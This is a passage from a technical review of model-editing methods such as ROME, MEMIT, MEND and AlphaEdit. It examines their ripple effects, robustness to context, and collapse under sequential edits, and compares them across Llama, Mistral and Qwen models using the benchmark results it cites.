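More recent results on RippleEdits show the same weakness. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested single MEMIT edits about popular subjects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Reliability was 99.8, but logical generalization was 18.6 and relation specificity was 38.0. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the three scores were 99.0, 22.1 and 40.6.

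Dong and colleagues also argue that RippleEdits partly tests whether the model agrees with Wikidata. If an edit says that someone graduated from a university, a follow-up question may ask for the university's city. A model that places the university in a different city than Wikidata does will be marked wrong even if it reasons correctly from the edit. Cohen and colleagues' filter was meant to prevent this, but studies that reuse the questions without the filter can still have this problem.

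Some edits also have more than one consistent outcome. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, Alice's father could become Carol's father, or the reverse. A benchmark that accepts only one of these answers may mark a consistent model wrong. Neither objection explains why logical scores barely change from their starting point in Pan and colleagues' results.

Dong and colleagues address this by working out the implied facts in advance and writing them into the model together with the original edit. They mine rules from Wikidata (for example, a father's wife is usually the mother) and ask the model to fill in the names. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 but lowered reliability from 99.8 to 90.0. MEMIT performs poorly when several simultaneous edits concern one subject, since they share nearly the same key but need different values. Because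 the improvement comes from making more edits, it doesn't show that a single edit can propagate by itself.

Medical facts are a demanding test of the same ability, because clinical questions rarely repeat the wording of the edited fact. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEditBench to test this, and reports that editing in a short answer often produces a superficial update that generalizes poorly. Having the model generate a rationale for the answer, then using that rationale as the edit target, improved both efficacy and generalization across several models and editing methods. How well an edit generalizes therefore depends on the target text as well as the weight-update formula.

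### Context that brings back the old fact

In the tests so far, little or no text comes before the question. In a conversation, earlier sentences can weaken an edit without mentioning the edited fact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the example of an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon. If the user has just asked who is in charge of developing the iPhone, the edited model may revert to Apple. In this example, the word "iPhone" received the most attention, and "Apple" gradually became more likely in the later layers. A MEMIT edit changes what earlier layers retrieve at Tim Cook's name, but later layers can still pick up Apple through another word.

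Park and colleagues built the CHED dataset to measure this. They started from CounterFact and used Wikidata to find words linked to the subject, the old object or the new object. GPT-4o mini then used each selected word in a sentence of at most 20 words, which goes before the edit prompt. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one such sentence is about FIBA, the basketball federation, regulating international competitions. The dataset covers 21,782 facts.

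In a preliminary test, MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9 per cent of the time when no sentence came before the prompt. The rate fell to 72.7 per cent after sentences with rare words linked to the old object, but only to 88.0 when the words were common, or rare but linked to the new object. The drop therefore comes mainly from words closely tied to the old fact, not from the extra text itself. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes another editing method, found a similar pattern on CHED. MEMIT scored lowest (70.4) after sentences with words linked to the old object and highest (77.8) after sentences that named the new one.

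Park and colleagues made CHED deliberately difficult by choosing words for their power to distract, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of the resulting sentences at only 3.4 out of 5 on average. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer failures, though people who ask about Tim Cook's employer are quite likely to have mentioned an Apple product. The researchers also found that the same sentence distracts the model more when it comes from the user than when it is part of the model's own reply.

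Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, changes how MEMIT finds the value vector. MEMIT averages over prefixes that begin with neutral words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses prefixes made from the subject, the old object and the new object. It also penalizes variation in the model's internal states across prefixes, so that the edit depends less on any particular context. They report that CoRE substantially narrows the gap between results with and without context while preserving general ability.

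### Instability that the usual scores miss

An edit can also make a model less certain without changing the answers that a benchmark checks. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that edits computed by least squares, as in ROME and MEMIT, cannot in general be isolated from unrelated inputs. ROME's formula supports this, because the fraction of the shift that reaches another input is zero only if kᵀC⁻¹k′ is exactly zero, which is almost never true of real keys. A single edit may disturb each unrelated input too little to change the model's answer, but the disturbances add up over successive edits.

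The researchers detect these small effects by varying the meaning of prompts in controlled ways, sampling the model's answers and estimating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty from gaps or conflicts in the model's knowledge. Least-squares edits and other weight-changing methods consistently raised uncertainty across several models and datasets. The researchers conclude that standard tests substantially overestimate how reliable single edits are. A model can become more uncertain without answering wrongly, so this result is better evidence of fragility than of lost knowledge. The loss of other facts about the edited subject is a more immediate problem, and a same-subject locality test can detect it after one edit.

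## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits?

ROME and MEMIT can make a single edit to a 7B or 8B model, but a long series of separate edits usually ruins the model. In most tests, answer accuracy and benchmark scores fall to almost zero at some point between 50 and 1,000 edits. MEMIT works better when it makes all the edits in one large batch, although most of the answers the model generates are still wrong.

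### Slow forgetting and sudden collapse on GPT-J

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records, one edit at a time, never editing the same subject twice. They avoided zsRE because its edits often failed to carry over from questions to statements. After a successful edit to a question such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", the model still failed about 70 per cent of the time to correctly complete the matching statement, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is".

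As the edits accumulated, the researchers checked whether new edits worked, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases.

ROME damaged the model in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, while the neighbourhood score fell steadily, a few earlier edits disappeared and the GLUE scores slipped. Checking only the newest edit each time would have given no warning of the second phase. After as few as 100 edits in one set and as many as 1,000 in another, a single update made the model lose most of the earlier edits and fail all four tasks, and new edits also began to fail. Gupta and colleagues call such an update a disabling edit.

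MEND did worse. It lost earlier edits almost immediately and failed to make new ones. Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on how much the weights could change, kept inserting new facts but retained only a handful of old ones.

The mismatched keys in ROME's original code, which Gupta and colleagues used, probably caused much of the sudden phase. With the corrected code, GPT-J still declined over 5,000 sequential edits, but much less.

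### A thousand edits on three newer models

The corrected code does not prevent collapse on newer models. Yang and colleagues used it in their QAEdit study to make 1,000 edits, one at a time, on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They chose QAEdit questions that all three models had answered wrongly before editing. The table gives scores from the stricter question-answering test, and its single-edit figures come from a larger set of questions.

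| Model | Method | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1 edit | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 92.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEND | 33.3 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 55.5 | 0.1 | 95.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 56.3 | 0.2 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MEND | 54.4 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 0.0 |
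| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 69.1 | 0.1 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 64.9 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 0.0 |

The locality scores are more concerning than the reliability scores because the models have lost nearly all their answers to unrelated questions, as well as their edits. If they had lost only the edits, the original model would still be intact.

Strict scoring explains little of this. Even with teacher forcing and trimmed answers, reliability on QAEdit was at most 11.4 per cent for ROME and 5.8 per cent for MEMIT. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 48.4 per cent in the usual test but only 2.2 per cent when the model had to write the answer itself. Its best result for written answers on any dataset was 13.1 per cent, on CounterFact with Mistral-7B. MEMIT scored zero for written answers on zsRE and CounterFact with all three models.

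Yang and colleagues write that all methods except FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, were nearly unusable, with "only 9.3% average reliability", but that average includes FT-M. FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent. Without it, the average is about 2.8 per cent, and most of that comes from WISE, which routes edited facts to a side memory. The 9.3 per cent figure therefore overstates how well ROME, MEMIT and MEND did.

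A plausible explanation for MEND's zeros is that its hypernetwork learns to edit the original model, and after many edits the weights no longer match that model's. The evidence for this is sound for Llama-2 and Mistral. The paper also reports zeros for MEND on Llama-3-8B at every batch size from 1 to 16, but these may come from incompatibility, which is the reason it gives for excluding MEND from its other Llama-3 results.

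These results suggest that newer models tolerate fewer ROME edits than GPT-J, which still scored 80.2 after 5,000 edits with the corrected code. However, the GPT-J score only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects, and none of these studies tested GPT-J the same way as the newer models.

### How many edits before benchmark scores fall?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured the loss of general ability after fewer edits. They edited the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, along with GPT-2 XL and the Pythia family. They applied edits from CounterFact one at a time, in a fixed random order. At intervals, they tested the edited model on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA.

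The table gives MMLU and GSM8K scores for the two base models. PMET is a locate-then-edit method closely related to MEMIT.

| Method | Edits | MMLU, Llama2-7B | GSM8K, Llama2-7B | MMLU, Mistral-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 62.3 | 40.0 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 61.5 | 40.0 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 38.6 | 16.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
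| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 62.1 | 39.7 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 20 | 45.9 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7 | 16.0 | – | – |

ROME is safe for about 20 edits on either model and MEMIT for about 50. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent, and Llama2-7B was barely better than that after 50 ROME edits. A score of zero is far below chance and means that the model no longer produces a recognisable choice. Li and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned empty strings or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect.

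One of their examples shows how the decline progresses. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30 per cent fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama2-7B correctly adds 60, 180 and 126 to get a total of 366, and it still does so after ten ROME or MEMIT edits. After 50, the ROME-edited model multiplies 3 by 3 and answers 9, while the MEMIT-edited model leaves out the first month and answers 306. After 100, the ROME-edited model produces no output, and the MEMIT-edited model gives only the third month's downloads, 126. MEMIT's average score on GSM8K had not fallen at 50 edits, though, so this one question can't establish when the decline begins.

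The intervals between measurements are too wide to show whether newer models collapse at a single edit, as GPT-J did. ROME's scores on Llama2-7B fell between 20 and 50 edits and again between 50 and 100, which could reflect a steep but gradual decline or several sudden drops.

PMET's results are a reason not to set a general limit on the number of edits. PMET left Llama2-7B almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but destroyed Mistral-7B by 20. Both are base models of similar size with gated MLPs, so a badly chosen setting for Mistral seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a basic difference between the models.

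MEND's results are harder to trust because the reports conflict. Li and colleagues list MEND in their text among the methods that degrade Llama2-7B, but their table shows almost no change after 1,000 edits, and in a figure caption they credit MEND with preserving the model's abilities. Yang and colleagues, however, found that 1,000 MEND edits reduced locality to zero on Llama-2-7b-chat. MEND may have preserved the model in Li and colleagues' tests by changing almost nothing, as it did on GPT-J with 10,000 CounterFact edits. Their benchmark scores can't rule this out, because they deliberately left out the usual measures of edit success. Different hypernetworks, or an evaluation that restored the weights between edits, could also explain the disagreement.

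The figures for GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, also need checking. Li and colleagues report that Llama2-7B scored zero on all four benchmarks after 100 GRACE edits, but Yang and colleagues found that its answers to unrelated questions did not change after 1,000. One GSM8K score for GRACE is listed as 88.6, six times the unedited model's score, and is presumably a misprint.

Safety scores changed less regularly. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests recognition of hateful text, most methods lowered Llama2-7B's scores within a few dozen edits. With many methods, the scores were then higher at 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was so disrupted by then that its scores were meaningless. Both benchmarks offer fixed choices, so a broken model can gain points by chance.

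### One large batch or several smaller ones?

MEMIT can write many facts in one update, which avoids a long series of edits. Two studies of Llama-3-8B seem to disagree on whether one large batch works best. Yoon and colleagues conclude that smaller batches applied in sequence can do better, while Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT performed best with all the edits in a single batch.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
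|---|---|---|
| Total edits | 4,096 | up to 1,000 |
| Batch sizes | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Layers edited | layer 1 only | EasyEdit's MEMIT, normally several layers |
| Dataset | CounterFact | QAEdit |
| Test of success | new object more probable than old | another model judges the written answer |
| Best batch size | 1,024 | 1,000, the largest tested |

Both studies support writing about 1,000 facts in a single batch. Yoon and colleagues found that four batches of 1,024 worked better than either one batch of 4,096 or a longer series of smaller batches. Yang and colleagues' 80 GB graphics card limited them to batches of 1,000, so they did not test the range in which Yoon and colleagues saw large batches fail. Yoon and colleagues conclude that smaller, more frequent batches are superior, which is true of 1,024 compared with 4,096, but not of 64 compared with 1,024.

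The studies conflict over edits made one at a time. Yoon and colleagues report that a single batch of 4,096 edits had lower efficacy, paraphrase and combined scores than any other batch size, including 4,096 separate edits. But Yang and colleagues' models were useless after 1,000 separate edits. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because a badly damaged model can still rank the new object above the old one. Yoon and colleagues also don't specify whether their scores cover all 4,096 edits or only the most recent ones. If they cover only recent edits, the scores don't measure forgetting of earlier ones, which is the main drawback of editing in sequence.

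The tuning may also favour batches of 1,024, because Yoon and colleagues tuned λ, MEMIT's weight on preserving ordinary outputs, only at that size. MEMIT's formula weighs λC against KKᵀ, which sums over all the new facts, so the λ that suits 1,024 facts may not suit 4,096.

In Yoon and colleagues' tests, making the same 4,096 edits in larger batches preserved neighbouring facts better, though fewer of the edits succeeded. When the researchers instead made a single update to a fresh model, it damaged neighbouring facts more as the batch grew from 16 to 4,096 edits. The two results are compatible because adding facts to an update does harm, but spreading the same facts over many updates does more.

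Making 1,000 edits does not look safe in either study. Yang and colleagues found that reliability on QAEdit was no higher than 30 per cent after 1,000 edits, whatever the batch size. FT-M did best with one edit at a time, the opposite of MEMIT's pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because FT-M fits the average of a batch, which can sacrifice individual facts, whereas MEMIT finds a separate value for each fact before combining them.

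### How later edits overwrite earlier ones

The formulas explain much of the advantage of editing in batches. Part of each ROME edit's shift also applies to other keys that overlap with its own, so a new edit partly overwrites any earlier edit whose key overlaps with the new one.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, C is diag(4, 1) and a first edit makes the matrix return (2, 0) for the key (1, 1). Suppose a second edit has the key (2, −1) and the value (2, 2). The matrix currently returns (1.6, −0.6) for that key, so the edit must shift the output by (0.4, 2.6). The fraction of this shift that reaches the first key is −0.5/2, or −0.25, by the side-effect formula given earlier. The output for the first fact therefore moves by (−0.1, −0.65), from (2, 0) to (1.9, −0.65).

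A joint update can avoid this. The matrix with rows (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3) returns the right value for both keys. MEMIT accounts for overlaps between the new keys when it writes a batch, but it keeps no record of those edits for the next batch. The covariance matrix C is computed from Wikipedia text using the unedited model, so the formula protects earlier edits only to the extent that their keys resemble those of ordinary text.

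Small overlaps between edits add up over a long series. If all edits are the same size and each later one shifts an earlier fact by 3 per cent of that size in a random direction, 1,000 edits move the fact by about 0.03 × √1000, or 95 per cent of one full edit. If the shifts all point the same way, 34 edits are enough to move it by a full edit.

Yang and colleagues observed this forgetting with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. They divided 100 QAEdit facts into five batches of 20 and tested every earlier batch after each update. The first batch's reliability started high but fell rapidly as MEMIT added later batches. Later batches had lower reliability from the start, before any other batch could overwrite them, so the model must also have become harder to edit.

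### Weights that drift without limit

A model might become harder to edit partly because its weights drift. Each ROME or MEMIT update is designed to preserve the outputs of the current matrix, which by the 500th edit include the errors from the previous 499. Neither formula has a term that pulls the matrix back towards its original weights.

MEMIT changes several layers, and a change in one alters the keys that reach the next. C still describes the keys of the original model, so it becomes a poorer guide to what needs protecting as edits accumulate. The search for values also caps each shift at a multiple of the starting vector's length, so if earlier edits have lengthened that vector, the cap allows a larger and potentially more damaging edit.

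Gupta and colleagues measured how far individual ROME edits moved the layer's weights. The average distance, adjusted for scale, was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for edits that disabled the model and 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for normal edits, a ratio of about 400. This links sudden collapse to unusually large updates. But the mismatched keys in ROME's code are known to produce huge updates, so the comparison is little help in understanding how the weights gradually grow under corrected code. That growth follows directly from the formulas, but it is unclear how much of the damage to Llama or Mistral it causes.

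### Small changes in fragile directions

A third explanation concerns the direction of the changes as well as their size. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a model's internal vectors normally vary so little in some directions that even a small edit overwhelms that variation.

Ren and colleagues tested editing methods after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after the full dataset. On the zsRE dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME and MEND rapidly fell to nearly zero on every score. The study compares ROME, MEMIT, MEND and six other methods that change or add parameters with two that use external memory. It covers Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a reasoning model based on Llama, with some further tests at 13 and 14 billion parameters. The facts come from zsRE and WikiData_counterfact,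 and a third dataset, ELKEN, describes whole events. The edited models write their answers freely, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges them by meaning.

The paper's locality scores evidently count correct answers, although the paper defines locality as giving the same answer as the unedited model. Under that definition, the unedited model would score 100, but the paper lists the unedited reasoning model at 15.5.

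The theory compares the change caused by an edit with the variation that was there before:

1. Run the unedited model on n texts and record the output vectors of one layer. Ren and colleagues use 100,000 prompts from C4, a collection of web text.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the outputs vary along them. The typical size of the outputs along direction k is σ_k/√n, where σ_k is that direction's singular value.
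3. Make the edit, record how the outputs change, and call the part of the change along direction k c_k.
4. Divide the change by the typical size:

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k.

Suppose outputs typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts them by 0.1 along both. The shift is trivial along the first direction, where R_k is 0.01, but ten times the normal variation along the second, where R_k is 10.

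ROME's formula does not protect against this. The matrix C reduces the edit's effect on inputs that are common in ordinary text, but the formula's measure of output disturbance counts a change of 0.1 the same in every direction, even one the model normally uses very little.

The theory rests on three assumptions. The model's outputs must vary far more along some directions than others, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. Each edit must be small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effects. The main directions must also stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits, so that R_k remains meaningful. If successive edits also shift the outputs in the same direction, R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues present this as a worst case and describe the framework as a hypothesis that others could disprove.

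The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 57 million times the smallest. Single-precision arithmetic can't resolve a ratio that large, so the smallest value may be little more than rounding error. The paper's measure of effective rank, roughly the number of directions in real use, is 3,249 out of 4,096 at that layer, a mild collapse in the part of the model where ROME usually makes its edits. At layer 31, the last, it is only 1,023.

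The third assumption fails quickly under ROME. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions at layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (close agreement). Agreement was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.005 after 100. By then ROME had disrupted the strongest directions as well as the fragile ones, so fragile directions could explain only the beginning of the collapse.

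The measurements of R_k after one edit look doubtful. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, R_k exceeded 1 in over 99.9 per cent of directions at nearly every layer reported. At layer 30, all three methods changed the output by the same average length, 9.00, but at layer 31 the change was at most 0.53. Three different methods should not have identical effects, and a change that large should not almost vanish one layer later. The figures may partly reflect a mismatch between the texts used before and after the edit. At layer 15 with AlphaEdit, the average R_k is about 1.1 once the largest value is removed. Even without an edit, comparing the outputs for two unrelated texts would give about 1.13 if the outputs followed a normal distribution.

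Ren and colleagues then tested whether editing results tend to be worse when R_k is larger. At successive points in a series of edits, they took the median R_k in each edited layer, averaged these medians across layers and compared the average with the four editing scores. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means the score always falls as R_k rises. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
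|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.86* | −0.42 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91* | −0.73* | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86* | −0.81* | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and also for MEMIT, except on generalization. None of the correlations for AlphaEdit is statistically significant. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit restricts its updates to directions meant to leave existing knowledge unchanged.

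These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The p-values imply only nine measurements per method, all taken along a series of edits. Both R_k and the damage grow as edits accumulate, so almost anything else that grows with the number of edits, such as the distance of the weights from their original values, would show a similar correlation with the damage.

Other results in the paper also suggest that R_k is not a sufficient explanation. After one edit, AlphaEdit's R_k values on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are as high as ROME's, yet AlphaEdit keeps working for far more edits. MEND pushes R_k above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions per layer, but its scores reach zero so quickly that Ren and colleagues had to leave it out of the correlations. A more convincing test would compare models after the same number of edits, with updates of equal size but different R_k, and check whether those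 with higher R_k lose more of their abilities.

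## Do the successor methods work on every model family?

The main successors to ROME, MEMIT and MEND can still work after thousands of edits, but usually only on some model families. The contrast is sharpest for AlphaEdit, which works fairly well on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits but leaves Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scoring no better than chance on ordinary benchmarks. Unsuitable settings seem a likelier cause than the models' architecture, though the published tests aren't enough to be sure.

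### How the successors try to prevent collapse

RECT computes a ROME update but applies only the largest few per cent of the weight changes, measured relative to each weight's original size. For example, if an update changes a weight of 2.0 by 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 by 0.05, the relative changes are 5 and 50 per cent. RECT would keep the second change before the first, although it is smaller in absolute terms. Applying fewer changes reduces the disturbance from each edit, but it doesn't specifically protect earlier edits.

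AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but makes the weight change respond only to a null space, the set of directions in which ordinary keys have almost no length. The edit therefore barely affects how ordinary keys pass through the matrix. Researchers at the National University of Singapore (NUS) developed the method. According to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*, many existing editing programs need just one more line of code to add this restriction.

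The calculation has three steps.

1. Split the key covariance matrix C into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives the average squared length of ordinary keys along it.
2. Build a projection matrix P that keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below a fixed threshold and removes the rest.
3. Find the update that best fits the new facts while acting only through P. Two penalties apply, one on changes to the outputs for earlier edits and one on the size of the update.

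With K and V for the new keys and values, as in MEMIT, and K_p for the keys of earlier edits, the result is

Δ = (V − WK) KᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + βI)⁻¹.

AlphaEdit's K_p term keeps a record of earlier edits, which MEMIT lacks. The L2 coefficient β controls how strongly the formula penalizes large updates. For a single fact with no earlier edits, the matrix's output moves a fraction q/(q + β) of the way to its target, where q = kᵀPk is the squared length of the part of the key k that P keeps.

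In the earlier two-dimensional example, W is the identity matrix, k = (1, 1) and v = (2, 0). If ordinary keys almost never use the second direction, so that C = diag(4, 0.01), a threshold of 0.02 keeps only that direction. With β = 1, q is 1 and the output for k moves halfway to its target, from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). The output for (1, 0) does not move. With the original C = diag(4, 1), both directions would be above the threshold and AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

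The protection is exact only if ordinary keys have no component in the permitted directions, and a threshold above zero allows a small one in each. Llama-3-8B's keys have 14,336 entries, so with a threshold of 0.02 the squared lengths of these components could add up to as much as 287.

RLEdit and UltraEdit build on MEND. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train its hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits, so that it can handle weights that earlier edits have changed. The editing losses serve as rewards, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. UltraEdit needs no hypernetwork. Like MEND, it takes the layer's input and gradient, but it rescales them with statistics updated after every round of edits and computes the weight change by linear algebra.

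WISE and GRACE, which the QAEdit study also tested, do not change the original weights. WISE depends on a router to send questions about edited facts to its side memory. GRACE stores the internal vector that an edited question produces at one layer and a replacement for it. If a later question produces a vector close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement.

### 3,000 edits on three models

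In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also run the QAEdit study, compared MEMIT and these methods, except GRACE, on three model families. They applied 3,000 edits from each of zsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a collection of recent facts from Wikipedia, to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edited models wrote their answers without teacher forcing. The researchers added an end marker to every target so that the edits would also teach the models to stop after the answer.

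They replaced locality with a measure they call capability, which is the average score on MMLU, GSM8K, Natural Questions, a sentiment test with two possible answers (SST2) and German-to-English translation. A model that guesses would score about 50 on SST2, 25 on MMLU and almost nothing on the other three, for an average of about 15. The table gives the results for zsRE.

| Method | Reliability, LLaMA3-8B | Capability, LLaMA3-8B | Reliability, Mistral-7B | Capability, Mistral-7B | Reliability, Qwen2.5-7B | Capability, Qwen2.5-7B |
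|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| RECT | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 59.3 |
| WISE | 4.2 | – | 15.9 | – | 7.7 | – |

AlphaEdit preserved almost all of LLaMA3-8B's capability but reduced Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to the level of guessing. Its worst result was on Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which MEMIT did best. If the guessing score of 15 counts as zero capability, MEMIT preserved about three-quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's capability and only a quarter of LLaMA3-8B's. So results on one model family are a poor guide to results on another, even for two methods this closely related.

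MEMIT's scores also look surprisingly high compared with the QAEdit study, where 1,000 MEMIT edits made one at a time left three models useless. Yang and colleagues tuned the batch size of every method, and MEMIT benefits from large batches, so their results describe 3,000 edits made in batches rather than one at a time.

AlphaEdit shows the same contrast on the other two datasets. On CounterFact, its reliability was 94.3 per cent with LLaMA3-8B, 6.7 with Mistral-7B and 32.2 with Qwen2.5-7B. On WikiBigEdit, the corresponding figures were 64.7, 3.4 and 4.8. Its capability scores on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded 17.5.

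An edited model can score high on reliability and still have lost most of its general ability. MEMIT reproduced 71.9 per cent of the CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B, but the model's capability score fell to 19.3, only a few points above guessing. AlphaEdit reproduced 32.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, but that model could also barely do anything else.

On LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither RLEdit nor UltraEdit lowered the model's capability score by more than two points on any dataset. On Mistral-7B, however, RLEdit reduced the score from 44.8 to between 21 and 36, depending on the dataset. UltraEdit preserved it almost completely on zsRE and CounterFact but reduced it to 25.4 on WikiBigEdit. None of the five baselines with capability scores preserved Mistral-7B's capability on all three datasets.

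A further test with 930 medical edits gave a similar ranking of the model families for RLEdit. Its reliability was 58.9 per cent on LLaMA3-8B and 60.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, but 21.2 per cent on Mistral-7B, where the model's capability dropped to 30.4. UltraEdit reached 44.5 per cent reliability on Mistral-7B and again left the model's capability almost unchanged.

Yang and colleagues also tested RLEdit and UltraEdit with up to 100,000 zsRE edits on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With both methods, capability declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits, and few of the edits succeeded. Both methods still collapse, but only after many times more edits than ROME or MEND.

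### RECT, WISE and GRACE in a second comparison

RECT failed on every family, so its problem is not specific to Mistral or Qwen. Ren and colleagues found the same when they edited in about 1,300 facts from a zsRE test set, one after another. RECT's final reliability was 0.2 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 5.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.5 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct. For single edits on Llama-2-13B, RECT scored 59.4 and ROME 57.4, so trimming does little harm at first. The disturbance that remains after trimming must still add up over a long series of edits.

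WISE's results depended more on the dataset than on the model family. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 4 to 16 per cent on zsRE and 30 to 38 per cent on WikiBigEdit. In Ren and colleagues' sequential runs on zsRE, it scored at most 8.2 per cent on the three 7B and 8B models. WISE protects the model by leaving the original weights alone, but an edit still fails if the router sends the question to the wrong memory or the side memory hasn't learned the answer.

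GRACE had the most even results across model families. After editing with the full zsRE set, Ren and colleagues measured reliability of 49.0 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 60.3 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 60.8 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. But generalization was at most 2.7 per cent, about the same as for the unedited models. A GRACE edit takes effect on the question used to make it but on almost no rewording of that question, so the method is closer to a lookup table than to a change in the model's knowledge.

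### AlphaEdit's success on Llama-3 is real but partial

Several groups have reproduced AlphaEdit's good results on Llama-3. Ren and colleagues measured reliability of 69.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full zsRE set, close to the 64.5 per cent that Yang and colleagues found after 3,000 edits on LLaMA3-8B. In their study of surface compliance, Gu, Huang and colleagues also found that most AlphaEdit edits held on Llama-3.

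AlphaEdit's reliability also declines gradually. In Ren and colleagues' runs on zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 83 per cent after one edit, 84 after 200, 80 after 500 and 74 after 1,000. MEMIT still had 71 per cent after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit's K_p term and projection should slow the decline, since each new update avoids both the earlier edits and the ordinary keys.

AlphaEdit protects facts about the edited subjects less well than benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues found that, on the false facts in WikiData_counterfact, its final reliability on the same model was 30.5 per cent, and the share of locality questions the model answered correctly fell from 30.2 to 1.3 per cent. Most of these questions concern the edited subject, and the projection can't separate two questions that share a key.

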